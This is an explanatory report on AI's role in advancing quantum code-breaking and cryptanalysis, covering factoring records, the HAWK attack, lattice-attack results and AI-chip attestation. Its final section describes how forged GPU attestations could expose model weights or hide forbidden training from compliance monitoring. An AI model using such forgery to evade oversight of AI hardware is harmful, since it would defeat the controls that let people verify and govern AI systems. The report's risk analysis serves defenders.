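According to *Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026), the largest quantum computers in June 2026 had 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and the largest demonstrations of error correction had at most about a hundred logical qubits. Company plans are far more ambitious. Most of the plans below come from roadmaps collected in *Brace for impact* (Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo, 2025), and QuEra's comes from *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026).

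| Hardware | Largest demonstrations | Company plans |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting circuits | one distance-7 logical qubit on Google's 105-qubit Willow; 1,121 physical qubits on IBM's Condor | Google: 1 million physical qubits |
| Trapped ions | 48 logical qubits on Quantinuum's Helios | IonQ: 2 million physical qubits by 2030 |
| Neutral atoms | up to 96 logical qubits (Harvard, MIT and QuEra); 1,180 physical qubits (Atom Computing) | QuEra: thousands of logical qubits by 2028–2029 |
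| Electron spins in silicon | two-qubit operations over 99% accurate on factory-made chips (Diraq) | Diraq: 10 million physical qubits by 2033 |

A machine could have 1,200 logical qubits and still be unable to break keys if they fail too often. Google's best distance-7 logical qubit failed about once in 1,300 rounds, while Gidney's attack allows one failure in 10¹⁵.

The roadmaps also deserve some suspicion, since companies use them to attract customers and investors. IonQ plans to go from about 100 qubits in 2025 to 2 million by 2030, which would mean doubling roughly every four months. Gershteyn and Alber, by comparison, assume that the best machine doubles in size every 1 to 2.5 years. *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025) tested how vendor roadmaps affect the date when Shor's algorithm becomes worthwhile, and it describes some of the roadmaps as overly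 optimistic.

Atoms are the hardest case to judge because different laboratories have shown different parts of the machine. Besides the 6,100-atom array and the 500-atom processor, one group has made 360,000 optical traps but has not yet filled them with atoms. Cain and colleagues think that these advances are compatible but that combining them will take substantial development.

### Turning savings into time

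Each time the requirement halves, engineers need one fewer doubling in machine size. If each doubling takes 1.0 to 2.5 years, the AI gains measured so far would save roughly the following amounts of time.

| AI contribution | Fewer physical qubits | Building time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Neural decoder | 12% | 2–6 months |
| Calibration by reinforcement learning | 15% | 3–7 months |
| Search for elliptic-curve circuits | about 2% | a month at most |
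| Memory code for the smallest atom design | up to 80% | up to 2.3–5.8 years |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The decoder and calibration figures are extrapolated from patches of distance 7 or less. The last row credits AI with the whole difference between the new memory code and an older one, although an ordinary search might have found a similar code. The savings matter only if the number of qubits is what limits the machine.

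Gains of different kinds multiply, so the decoder and the calibration together would cut the number of qubits needed by about 25%, bringing a code-breaking quantum computer forward by 5 to 13 months. That is useful to a builder but small compared with the uncertainty in any forecast of when such a computer will arrive.

AI could have a larger effect by making new ideas arrive faster. Suppose an attack needs R physical qubits and the best machine has N. If the machine doubles in size every h years and the requirement halves every r years, they meet after

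$$t = \frac{\log_2(R/N)}{1/h + 1/r}$$

years. Take Google's estimate of 500,000 qubits for an elliptic-curve key, a machine with 1,200, and a doubling every 1.5 years. If the requirement stayed fixed, they would meet after 13 years. If it kept halving every 1.4 years, they would meet after 6.3 years, and if AI doubled the pace of that decline, after 4.2.

On these assumptions, ordinary progress in algorithms and codes brings the date forward by nearly seven years, and AI brings it forward by about two more. But after 4.2 years the attack would need only about 8,000 qubits, which is close to the limit described above and probably fewer than the surface code would allow. The formula also covers only the number of qubits, and having enough of them doesn't help if they are too noisy or can't run long enough.

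### Why AI might bring the date forward a lot

A better program can help more than a percentage suggests, because it may make a whole design practical. For example, the half-million-qubit atomic processor uses the surface code, although its designers considered codes that would need 100,000 qubits or fewer. Decoding those codes would have taken 30 to 100 milliseconds, which would have slowed the machine too much. The neural decoder that Gu and colleagues built for qLDPC codes takes about 40 microseconds per round. If it worked as well on larger codes, the smaller design might become usable without any change to the atoms.

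Robert Huang believes the team behind the 10,000-atom design would have given up without AI, which supports the same conclusion. Saving an idea that people would have abandoned is worth more than slightly improving one they were already pursuing, although it is hard to know what the team would have done without AI.

AI is also getting better at problems whose answers a computer can check. In ECDSA.Fail, Long and colleagues had to test only one component of an attack. The RSA search covered a whole circuit, which saves qubits by using shorter registers that overflow about once in 10 billion cases. Random tests would almost never catch such an error, so Li and colleagues proved limits on how often it could happen and also tested representative circuits across every prime. Better checking lets AI search larger parts of an attack, and this advance took only months.

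The best measurement of how much AI speeds up research comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Later that month, METR reported that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization tasks. Designing decoders, codes and attack circuits involves a lot of this kind of work, so a twofold speed-up there seems plausible, and it could be larger.

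### Why hardware may set the pace

METR's estimate may not apply to hardware. An AI laboratory runs its experiments on computers, and a program can often score the results. A team developing a quantum chip has to manufacture, wire, cool and measure it before finding out whether a change helped. Adding more AI agents doesn't shorten that wait, as Yankelevich and colleagues found when calibrating chips.

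A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose T₀ years of work remain and AI makes a fraction a of it s times as fast. The time left is

$$T = T_0\left(1-a+\frac{a}{s}\right)$$

For example, if six years of work remain and AI speeds up 40% of it tenfold, the other 60% still takes 3.6 years and the accelerated part takes 0.24 years, for a total of about 3.8 years. Even an unlimited speed-up of that part would leave 3.6 years. With the twofold speed-up that METR found in AI research, the total would be 4.8 years.

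The share of the work that AI can speed up therefore matters more than how much AI speeds it up. If the share rose from 40% to 60%, a tenfold speed-up would leave 2.8 years instead of 3.8. Nobody has measured this share for quantum computing, and 40% is only an example.

The formula is also too simple because it treats the work as a sequence. In practice, teams design decoders while others make chips. If the chips take six years and the decoders three, finishing the decoders sooner saves no time. But a better error-correcting code can reduce the number of chips needed, so software can shorten the hardware work too. This is the main reason not to treat the 3.6 years as a firm limit.

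Jeff Thompson and Mark Saffman, physicists who build these machines, have questioned the speed and endurance that the 10,000-atom design assumes. Both work for competing companies, but the researchers who proposed the design also list large gaps.

One of those gaps is laser power. Accurate operations between atoms need intense light, and laboratories have achieved them only over regions containing a few hundred atoms. Cain and colleagues point out that the laser is in use only 0.1% of the time, so sweeping the beam across different regions could let it reach a thousand times as many atoms. An AI agent could help design and tune such a system, but somebody would still have to build it and find out what goes wrong.

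Larger machines also bring new problems. The designers of the half-million-qubit atomic processor believe that a machine with several hundred thousand atoms will have to be built from linked modules. On superconducting chips, the gain from Sycamore to Willow came mostly from better-made qubits.

Funding may also affect how soon a code-breaking machine is built. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Bank of America strategist*, the bank estimates that the quantum industry's annual revenue has only recently passed $1 billion. Companies will therefore depend heavily on investors and governments to pay for machines hundreds of times larger than today's. If AI reduces the size of the machine required, it will also reduce the cost, but the industry will still have to pay for several generations of hardware that can't break today's encryption.

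### What the dated forecasts assume about AI

Few forecasts give both a date and a role for AI, and the most detailed ones don't include AI in their calculations.

Dallaire-Demers and colleagues say a machine able to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key could first plausibly arrive between 2027 and 2033. They plotted the falling estimates of what an attack requires on the same scale as companies' roadmaps, then looked for where the lines cross. The earliest crossings are in the late 2020s, and more cautious ones cluster in the early 2030s. They call the result a "calibrated overlay", not a prediction.

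This comparison doesn't include AI as a variable, but AI could affect the window indirectly through three things that, according to the paper, would move it: a reliable supply of special states for Toffoli gates, enough code distance for attacks lasting several hours, and control electronics that keep up with the checks. AI is already used on parts of all three. But the window depends at least as much on whether companies deliver what they have promised, and companies may already assume help from AI in their roadmaps, so adding a separate AI speed-up could count the same gain twice.

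Gershteyn and Alber give about a one-in-six chance of a code-breaking machine by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Their model combines hardware growth, falling requirements for code-breaking, a delay of 2 to 12 years to make a large machine work reliably, and expert surveys. The surveys centre on 2038–2040, and the engineering part of the model centres on about 2052. The 2035 estimate therefore depends partly on how much weight the surveys get, rising from 8% when they count for a quarter to 24% when they count for three-quarters. Both authors come from outside the field and have held cryptocurrencies that such a machine would threaten.

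Their model has no term for AI, and it assumes that requirements will halve only every 4 to 20 years, much slower than the halving every 1.4 years between 2019 and 2025. With the midpoints of their ranges, the formula for t above gives 13.3 years until there are enough qubits. Replacing their 12-year halving time with 1.4 years shortens this to 6.8 years. A slower decline is defensible because the requirement is approaching its limit, but assuming one leaves little room for a burst of AI-driven discoveries.

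Bank of America strategist Haim Israel told The Jerusalem Post in October 2026 that the bank had moved its estimate forward to 2030, and that AI was helping researchers control qubits and reduce errors. The article gives no calculation linking AI to the earlier date. PwC's *AI is accelerating arrival of Q-Day* (2026) also says that AI is helping to reduce the resources an attack needs. Neither is strong evidence about the date, since a bank and a consultancy have less direct knowledge of the hardware than the laboratories building it.

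A forecast that properly accounted for AI would estimate its effect on the number of qubits required, the growth of hardware and the delay before a large machine works. There is good evidence only for the first. The measured savings in qubits suggest that AI has brought the date forward by between a few months and a few years, though the upper end of that range depends mostly on one memory code. To bring the date forward much further, AI would probably also have to speed up the design, manufacture and testing of hardware.

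### The sceptics' reply

Someone can accept all of these savings and still doubt that a code-breaking quantum computer will arrive early. Gershteyn and Alber write, "Every 2026 reduction shrinks the requirement; none builds the machine." They conclude that today's hardware, with 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, is still 400 to 500 times too small for an attack needing about 500,000.

That comparison is already out of date. They call the 500,000-qubit attack the most aggressive estimate of 2026, but the 10,000-atom design came out two months before their paper. That design needs only about eight times as many atoms as the largest neutral-atom array in their survey. Sceptics have a stronger argument about the quality of the qubits and how long they can run. The 10,000-atom machine would need almost three years of nearly error-free operation, and building larger arrays doesn't show that this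 is possible.

The lack of small-scale demonstrations also supports the sceptics. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues report that nobody has yet run the whole of Shor's algorithm on an elliptic curve of the type Bitcoin uses, even a tiny one. They published a series of test problems so that outsiders can follow progress, from a 6-bit key that a person can break by hand up to the full 256 bits. If a code-breaking machine were two or three years away, one might expect somebody to have solved the easiest of these with Shor's algorithm.

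This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test problems may not be solved at a steady rate. Even the 6-bit problem needs error-corrected logical qubits that can carry out a complete computation, and that may be the hardest part. The full problem needs more than a thousand logical qubits and vastly more gates, but a team that could solve the 6-bit problem would already know how to build the parts. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues warn that progress could come abruptly and that teams may not publish it. In 2025, Gidney did not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he supported phasing out vulnerable systems starting that year because he did not want security to depend on slow progress.

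## What AI has found against the mathematics of encryption

Today's encryption could be broken before a capable quantum computer exists if someone finds a fast way to factor large numbers or compute discrete logarithms on ordinary computers. Forecasts of when a quantum computer will break encryption usually assume that nobody will find one first. Mathematicians have not proved that no such method exists. They trust that these problems are hard because decades of attempts have failed, and AI has made attempts much easier to run. An organization that plans to replace its cryptography shortly before a quantum computer arrives could therefore be too late even if it predicts the arrival date correctly.

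AI contributed to three kinds of attack in 2026. Researchers set records by using it to run a known factoring method more efficiently. Two companies' models found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and the companies are keeping the details secret. Models also found attacks on post-quantum schemes, which are meant to replace the schemes used today.

### Factoring records and the distance to RSA-2048

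On 19 September 2026, an Anthropic researcher factored RSA-896, an 896-bit (270-digit) challenge number, with the help of the company's Claude model. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the work ran on idle GPUs. The previous record, the 260-digit RSA-260, had stood for just over two weeks.

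The best method known for factoring a large number N on an ordinary computer is the number field sieve. It looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. For N = 77, the numbers 9 and 2 work, because 9² is 81, which leaves 4, and 2² is also 4. Their difference, 7, and their sum, 11, are the factors of 77. When N is large, nobody can find such a pair directly, so the sieve collects a huge number of relations between numbers that have only small prime factors. It then solves an enormous system of equations to find a combination in which every prime appears an even number of times, which makes both sides squares. Processors can collect relations independently, so spare GPUs and well-tuned code help a lot at that stage.

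Better code doesn't change how quickly the work grows with the size of N, which is roughly

$$W(N) \approx \exp\left(1.923\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

| Number | Size | Work compared with RSA-896 |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | 0.4 times |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | 1 |
| 1,024-bit RSA key | 1,024 bits | 30 times |
| 2,048-bit RSA key | 2,048 bits | 35 billion times |

These ratios are rough because the formula omits some terms, but the last one is too large for the omission to matter. Even if a single GPU had factored RSA-896 in a year, a 2,048-bit key would take 35 billion GPU-years. If AI made the code a thousand times more efficient, it would still take 35 million GPU-years. Ivezic also concludes that RSA-2048 remains out of reach of ordinary computers.

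Keys of 1,024 bits are much more vulnerable. An organization with a large computing cluster could break one, since doing so takes 30 times the work of factoring RSA-896. Old equipment that still depends on these keys was already overdue for replacement.

The records are therefore weak evidence about the safety of current RSA keys. They show that one researcher with an AI model can now do work that used to take a specialist team, but threatening 2,048-bit keys would need a method whose computing time grows more slowly as keys get longer.

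### The weaknesses announced in December

On 2 December 2026, the US government announced that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The announcement came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects classified systems, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House. Three days later, in the joint statement described at the start of this reference, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the announcement referred to their findings.

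The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, quoted in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, calls such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined the two AI companies in supporting a faster move to post-quantum cryptography.

The public information is very limited.

| Question | What the companies and agencies have disclosed |
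|---|---|
| Where are the weaknesses? | In the underlying mathematics, not in faulty software |
| Do they affect the US post-quantum standards? | No |
| Are they connected to Anthropic's papers on lattice cryptography? | No |
| Are they an immediate threat to the public? | No |
| Which systems do they affect? | "Some" cryptography in use, not named |
| How much easier do they make an attack? | Withheld |
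| Would an attack need a quantum computer? | Withheld |
| Did the two companies find the same weaknesses? | Withheld |
| When did they find them? | "In recent months", with exact dates withheld |

The size of the gain matters most, because cryptographers use "weakness" for both minor and severe flaws. An attack that takes 2¹²⁰ steps instead of 2¹²⁸ is 256 times faster and would merit a research paper, but nobody could run it. An attack that takes 2⁶⁰ steps would be an emergency. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has made clear whether the discoveries completely break the affected systems or only weaken their mathematical assumptions. He thinks the joint statement suggests that a complete break is not close. That is a reasonable reading, but it relies on the companies'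 wording, since they have published nothing that outsiders can test.

NIST, the US agency that sets civilian cryptography standards, issued a statement on 3 December that added little. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), NIST said it was confident in the post-quantum standards after a review of the research Anthropic had reported. That research seems to be the published lattice papers. NIST also promised an earlier timetable for retiring cryptography that a quantum computer could break, but named no affected algorithm.

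Soghoian collects several outsiders' guesses about the findings. These guesses conflict in scope and in how they were reached. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, though this may be a precaution rather than a description of the findings. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, tried to infer what was affected from the algorithms that the NSA told its users to remove. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, passed on a source's claim that one common elliptic curve was "broken", but cautioned that cryptographers use that word differently from most people.

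One problem with Valsorda's inference is that, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, none of the algorithms on the NSA's removal list was approved for national security systems in the first place. The agency could have wanted to remove them regardless of what the AI companies found, and its guidance doesn't describe any of them as broken or weakened. The guidance also allows larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. That is hard to reconcile with the more extreme rumours that all of today's public-key cryptography had collapsed, but none of this evidence is good enough to identify which systems are affected.

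### A "significant" threat that is not "immediate and widespread"

Two official descriptions from 2 December seem to disagree. In its press release, the NSA warned of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the joint statement, the NSA and the other two agencies judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

The press release applies "significant" to the new discoveries and the existing danger from quantum computers taken together, while the joint statement assesses only the AI advances. The press release also addresses people who run classified and military systems, whose information may have to stay secret for decades. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. A weakness that nobody can exploit this year can therefore still be significant, because it could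 eventually expose a message recorded this year.

The agencies' wording rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. The threat could still be immediate for a few targets, or widespread but several years away. The companies' statement that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" doesn't settle this either, because a few valuable targets are not the public. The wording isn't evidence for either possibility, though, since the agencies may simply have chosen cautious language.

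### The attack on HAWK

AI has also found problems in schemes designed to replace today's cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US post-quantum signature standard. Anthropic's own account, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher found the attack, which effectively halves the strength of a HAWK key. Key strength is usually given as the exponent in a power of two, so halving it would reduce the work needed to break a scheme from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴.

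The model took 60 hours to find the attack, at a usage cost of about $100,000, whereas experts had been examining HAWK for two years. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) attributes the attack to a mathematical symmetry that nobody had noticed. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, Ivezic reports. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack harmed no users and probably protected people who would have used it later.

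The same model improved an attack on a shortened form of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data once two parties share a key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, at least ten in the full version, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the full version's safety margin. The new attack on seven rounds is 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier one. This is a much smaller result than the one on HAWK, because it reduces the strength of a version nobody uses by less than ten bits.

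People spent weeks checking these findings, while the model needed 60 hours for the HAWK attack. Experts have to check the argument for an attack that is too slow to run at full size, whereas a factored number or a point-addition circuit can be tested directly. This checking may become the bottleneck as models produce more such attacks.

### How lattice schemes hide a key

Anthropic's most discussed result concerns ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main US post-quantum standards for key exchange and signatures. Both rely on a problem called learning with errors, which amounts to solving equations that are slightly wrong.

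Suppose the secret is the pair x = 3, y = 5, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 17. The expression 2x + 7y equals 41, which leaves 7, but the published value is 8. The expression 4x + y equals 17, which leaves 0, but the published value is 16, or one less than 0. With the exact values, anyone could find x and y by school algebra. The errors are small, but solving a large system means multiplying and subtracting many equations, and the errors grow until they drown the answer. In general, an attacker sees a table of coefficients A and a list b, where

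$$b = As + e \pmod q$$

and has to find the secret s without knowing the small errors e. The possible values of As form a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the secret amounts to finding the grid point closest to b.

In an unstructured lattice scheme, the coefficients in the table A are unrelated. For a secret of 512 numbers, a 512-by-512 table has 262,144 coefficients, which makes the scheme slow and its keys large. The smallest version of ML-KEM builds a table of that size from four 256-by-256 blocks. Within a block, each row is the row above it shifted one place, with a change of sign where a number wraps around. Each block is therefore determined by its first row, so the whole table can be built from four rows of 256 numbers, or 1,024 numbers in total.

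Cryptographers call this a module lattice. Its two important parameters are n, the width of a block, and k, the number of blocks along each side. (ML-DSA's tables don't have to be square, but they use the same kind of block.) The regular pattern makes the standards fast and compact. It also gives attackers something to exploit, which has long worried cryptographers.

### A fast attack on very large lattices

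On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern, which unreleased Claude models had helped to produce. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time, leaving out less important factors, as

$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry that formed in late November to assess such discoveries. In the formula, poly(k) grows like some fixed power of k. If k stays the same, the running time is quasi-polynomial in n, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential.

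An algorithm of this kind can be extremely good for large problems and useless for small ones. The invented figures below show why by comparing an attack that takes 2^(n/2) steps with one that takes n^(16 log n) steps, where the logarithm is base 2 and 16 stands in for poly(k).

| Block width n | Exponential attack | Quasi-polynomial attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
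| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² | 2³¹³⁶ |

The quasi-polynomial attack is far slower at a width n of 256 and becomes the faster one only somewhere above 4,096. The standards fix n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising k, which also raises the exponent of the new attack.

CIRG used AI models to optimize the attack and estimate how much computation it would really take. Even against the smallest versions of the two standards, and with assumptions that favour the attacker, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. By comparison, Gidney's attack on 2,048-bit RSA needs 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, or about 2³³. CIRG adds that older attacks on the standards need vastly less computation than the new one but are still far from practical.

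Writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) also concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results do not break lattice cryptography. NSA guidance issued two days after the release left the lattice standards unchanged.

CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon. Judging by the formula, reducing poly(k) would help much more than speeding up each step. In the invented example at n = 256, making every step a million times faster would take only 20 off the exponent of 2¹⁰²⁴, while cutting poly(k) from 16 to 4 would bring the attack down to 2²⁵⁶. That would still be impossible to run. Two or three such improvements in a row would be alarming, but nobody knows whether they exist.

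According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), the result makes Anthropic somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. The company still counts them among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

### Better news for unstructured lattices

The new algorithm doesn't work on unstructured lattices, because they have no repeating pattern. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream schemes that use unstructured lattices. It also found no better attack with ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, structured or unstructured. Otto reports that three companion papers strengthened confidence in unstructured lattices, and CIRG considers the findings meaningful evidence for their security.

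A failed search for an attack is better evidence that a system is secure when more effort went into it. Months of failure by a model that could break HAWK in 60 hours would be much stronger evidence than a single afternoon's. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they spent on each. These reports could become one of AI's more useful contributions to cryptography, since people rarely publish their failed attacks.

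CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. It advises using the highest security level an application can support, and combining two schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. It also wants standards bodies to approve more varied designs, even if they are less efficient. NIST has already chosen HQC, which doesn't use lattices, as a backup for key exchange.

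Other recent work points the same way as Anthropic's. CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. They build on OpenAI's refutation in October of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) gives an algorithm for lattices of the ML-KEM type with a running time of about

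$$2^{\,n/(2\ln\ln n)}$$

where n is now the length of the whole secret, not the width of a block. The improvement comes from dividing by ln ln n, which grows extraordinarily slowly. It is 1.8 when n is 512 and only 2.6 when n is a million. For n = 512 the formula gives about 2¹⁴⁰ steps, ignoring terms that could change the figure a lot, and the method needs a similar amount of memory. It matters to theorists because it is slightly better than exponential, but it is no use to an attacker.

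*A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) presents an algorithm for a quantum problem closely related to learning with errors. For now, there is no attack on ordinary learning with errors, because the algorithm needs a quasi-polynomial number of specially prepared quantum states and the known way of turning learning with errors into this problem provides only a polynomial number. The way the author found the algorithm may be more important than the result. The main idea came from ChatGPT-5.6 Sol in a conversation in July 2026, and a later model suggested an optimization. So research of this kind no longer depends on models that only the leading companies can use.

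### Did the publicity outrun the evidence?

The announcements caused a good deal of alarm. According to Otto, The Guardian reported on 28 November that AI companies were holding back findings that might upend internet security. The research Anthropic published two days later had no practical effect on that security. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, calls the earlier rumours overblown, and Matishak and Martin report a backlash among security experts. The government then issued a warning that referred to different findings, and many people confused the two. Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

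Cryptographers have reason to be wary of dramatic claims about lattices. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes a result announced in the summer that, if correct, would have been much worse for the new standards than Anthropic's. By 15 August, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had shown that the algorithm discards information it needs, so no repair to the proof could make it work.

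False alarms also do harm. Soghoian fears a hurried upgrade as large as the effort before 2000 to stop date errors from crashing computers, but without the years of planning and testing. A rushed change to cryptography can take important systems down. Someone who hears only that AI has weakened the post-quantum standards may instead wait for better ones, and so keep using cryptography that is easier to break.

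Anthropic and OpenAI reply that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. HAWK supports their case, because its designers could withdraw it before anyone relied on it.

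The criticism seems weak when applied to the lattice papers. Anthropic gave drafts to independent cryptographers and the government on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and CIRG published its assessment on the same day as the papers. Readers could see at once that the attack would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Much of the alarm came from rumours that began before the release, and an earlier announcement might have prevented them.

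The criticism has more force against the December warning. Without knowing which systems are affected, a bank can't tell whether to replace its web certificates or its payment terminals first. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret, so the people best able to calm or confirm the fears can't speak. He also notes that much of the field distrusts the NSA, which has been the most useful official source. Google withheld its attack circuits in March but published a proof of their existence and size, and Anthropic and OpenAI have offered nothing comparable.

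The case for secrecy is also stronger here than it was for Google's circuits, because an attacker might be able to use the new weaknesses without waiting for a quantum computer. Defenders need fewer details than usual, because whichever system is affected, the remedy is to replace RSA and elliptic curves with the post-quantum standards, which was already necessary. The missing details would still help them decide which systems to replace first and how much disruption to accept to finish sooner.

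The findings probably won't stay secret for long, though. The companies have restricted access to them and are adding safeguards so that their models won't help people develop attacks on widely used cryptography. But Gidney's objection to Google's secrecy applies here too, since announcing the findings encourages others to look. Two companies found weaknesses separately, within months of each other, and other laboratories are building models that may soon be as capable. A new mathematical idea may take longer to rediscover than Google's circuit did, but defenders can't count on having the years it normally takes to replace cryptography.

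## The time left to secure the systems that govern AI

Companies can replace vulnerable cryptography in software with an update. Replacing it in chips is much harder, and several systems that protect or monitor AI depend on cryptography built into chips.

Signed firmware is low-level code that a chip loads only if the manufacturer has signed it. In attestation, the chip itself signs a statement of which device it is and what software it runs. Developers use attestation to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. They can keep the weights encrypted until a chip has shown that it runs approved software. Researchers have also proposed having chips sign records of where they are or what they have computed, so that an inspector could check compliance with export rules or with limits on large training runs.

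All of these systems rely on signatures that only the real chip or its manufacturer should be able to produce. An attacker who can calculate private keys from public ones could forge those signatures.

### How an AI chip proves its identity

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, burns a private key into tiny fuses in each GPU during manufacture, so nobody can change it later. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how the H100 GPU uses this key. When the GPU starts, it combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to create a second key, the attestation key. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and further certificates link the fused key to NVIDIA's root certificate.

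A program called a verifier checks every signature in this chain and checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. The GPU then sends a report, signed with the attestation key, that contains 64 measurements of its firmware and configuration. The verifier compares these measurements with a list of approved values, which NVIDIA has also signed. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the same process for the newer Blackwell GPUs.

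NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists five attesting components in the switch tray that links the GPUs in the GB200 NVL, a current AI system. All five sign with ECDSA on the P-384 curve, a form of elliptic-curve cryptography that Shor's algorithm would break. The document doesn't cover the GPUs themselves, and *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) doesn't specify which algorithm they use. The GPUs very likely use elliptic curves too, since NVIDIA's network cards also sign with P-384.

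The next generation of hardware may be no different. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists newer switches and network cards that still use version 1.1 of the attestation protocol, which predates the post-quantum standards.

P-384 keys are longer than the 256-bit keys in the attack designs described earlier, but this adds little protection. If the number of logical qubits grows in proportion to the key's length and the number of Toffoli gates with the cube of that length, Google's attack would need about 1,800 logical qubits instead of 1,200 and about 300 million gates instead of 90 million. It would then take about an hour and a quarter instead of 23 minutes.

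### What a forger could do

The attacker wouldn't need to touch a chip, because the certificates contain the public keys. The damage would depend on which private key the attacker recovered.

| Private key | What an attacker could forge |
|---|---|
| One chip's identity or attestation key | Reports that appear to come from that chip |
| A key NVIDIA uses to certify chips | Identities for any number of chips that don't exist |
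| The key for the approved measurements | A list that approves altered firmware |
| The firmware-signing key | Firmware that real chips will load |

NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a setup in which a model's owner registers a fingerprint of the approved software before the system releases any production keys. An attacker with a forged report could make an ordinary computer look like an approved GPU, obtain the key and decrypt the model's weights. Under a scheme for monitoring training, a data centre could use forged reports to disguise a forbidden project as other work.

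Revoking certificates wouldn't help much. NVIDIA might never learn of the attack, because a forged signature looks exactly like a real one. If it found out and revoked a key that certifies many chips, all the genuine chips certified by that key would also fail the check.

Attestation already has other weaknesses. NVIDIA doesn't claim to protect against sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package and probing the circuits. A skilled owner might extract a key that way, but would risk destroying the chip and gain only one identity. Recovering one of NVIDIA's certifying keys would let an attacker create as many identities as they wanted.

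### Why secrets and signatures face different deadlines

The NSA's warning about traffic recorded now and decrypted later also applies to AI chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the CPU and GPU agree on a shared key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Shor's algorithm would break the usual forms of this exchange. Gu and colleagues found that every key protecting the H100's traffic comes from a single secret set up at the start of the session. Someone who recorded a whole session in 2026 and later broke the exchange could therefore read everything in it, including any weights sent to the GPU, even if the system was upgraded in 2030.

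How much this matters depends on how long a model's weights need to stay secret. Competitors may have little interest in a five-year-old model, but if the model could help someone build a weapon, its weights might have to stay secret for much longer.

Forged attestations matter only while someone still relies on the signing key. If a verifier checked a real report in 2026 and acted on it, a forgery made in 2035 can't change that decision.

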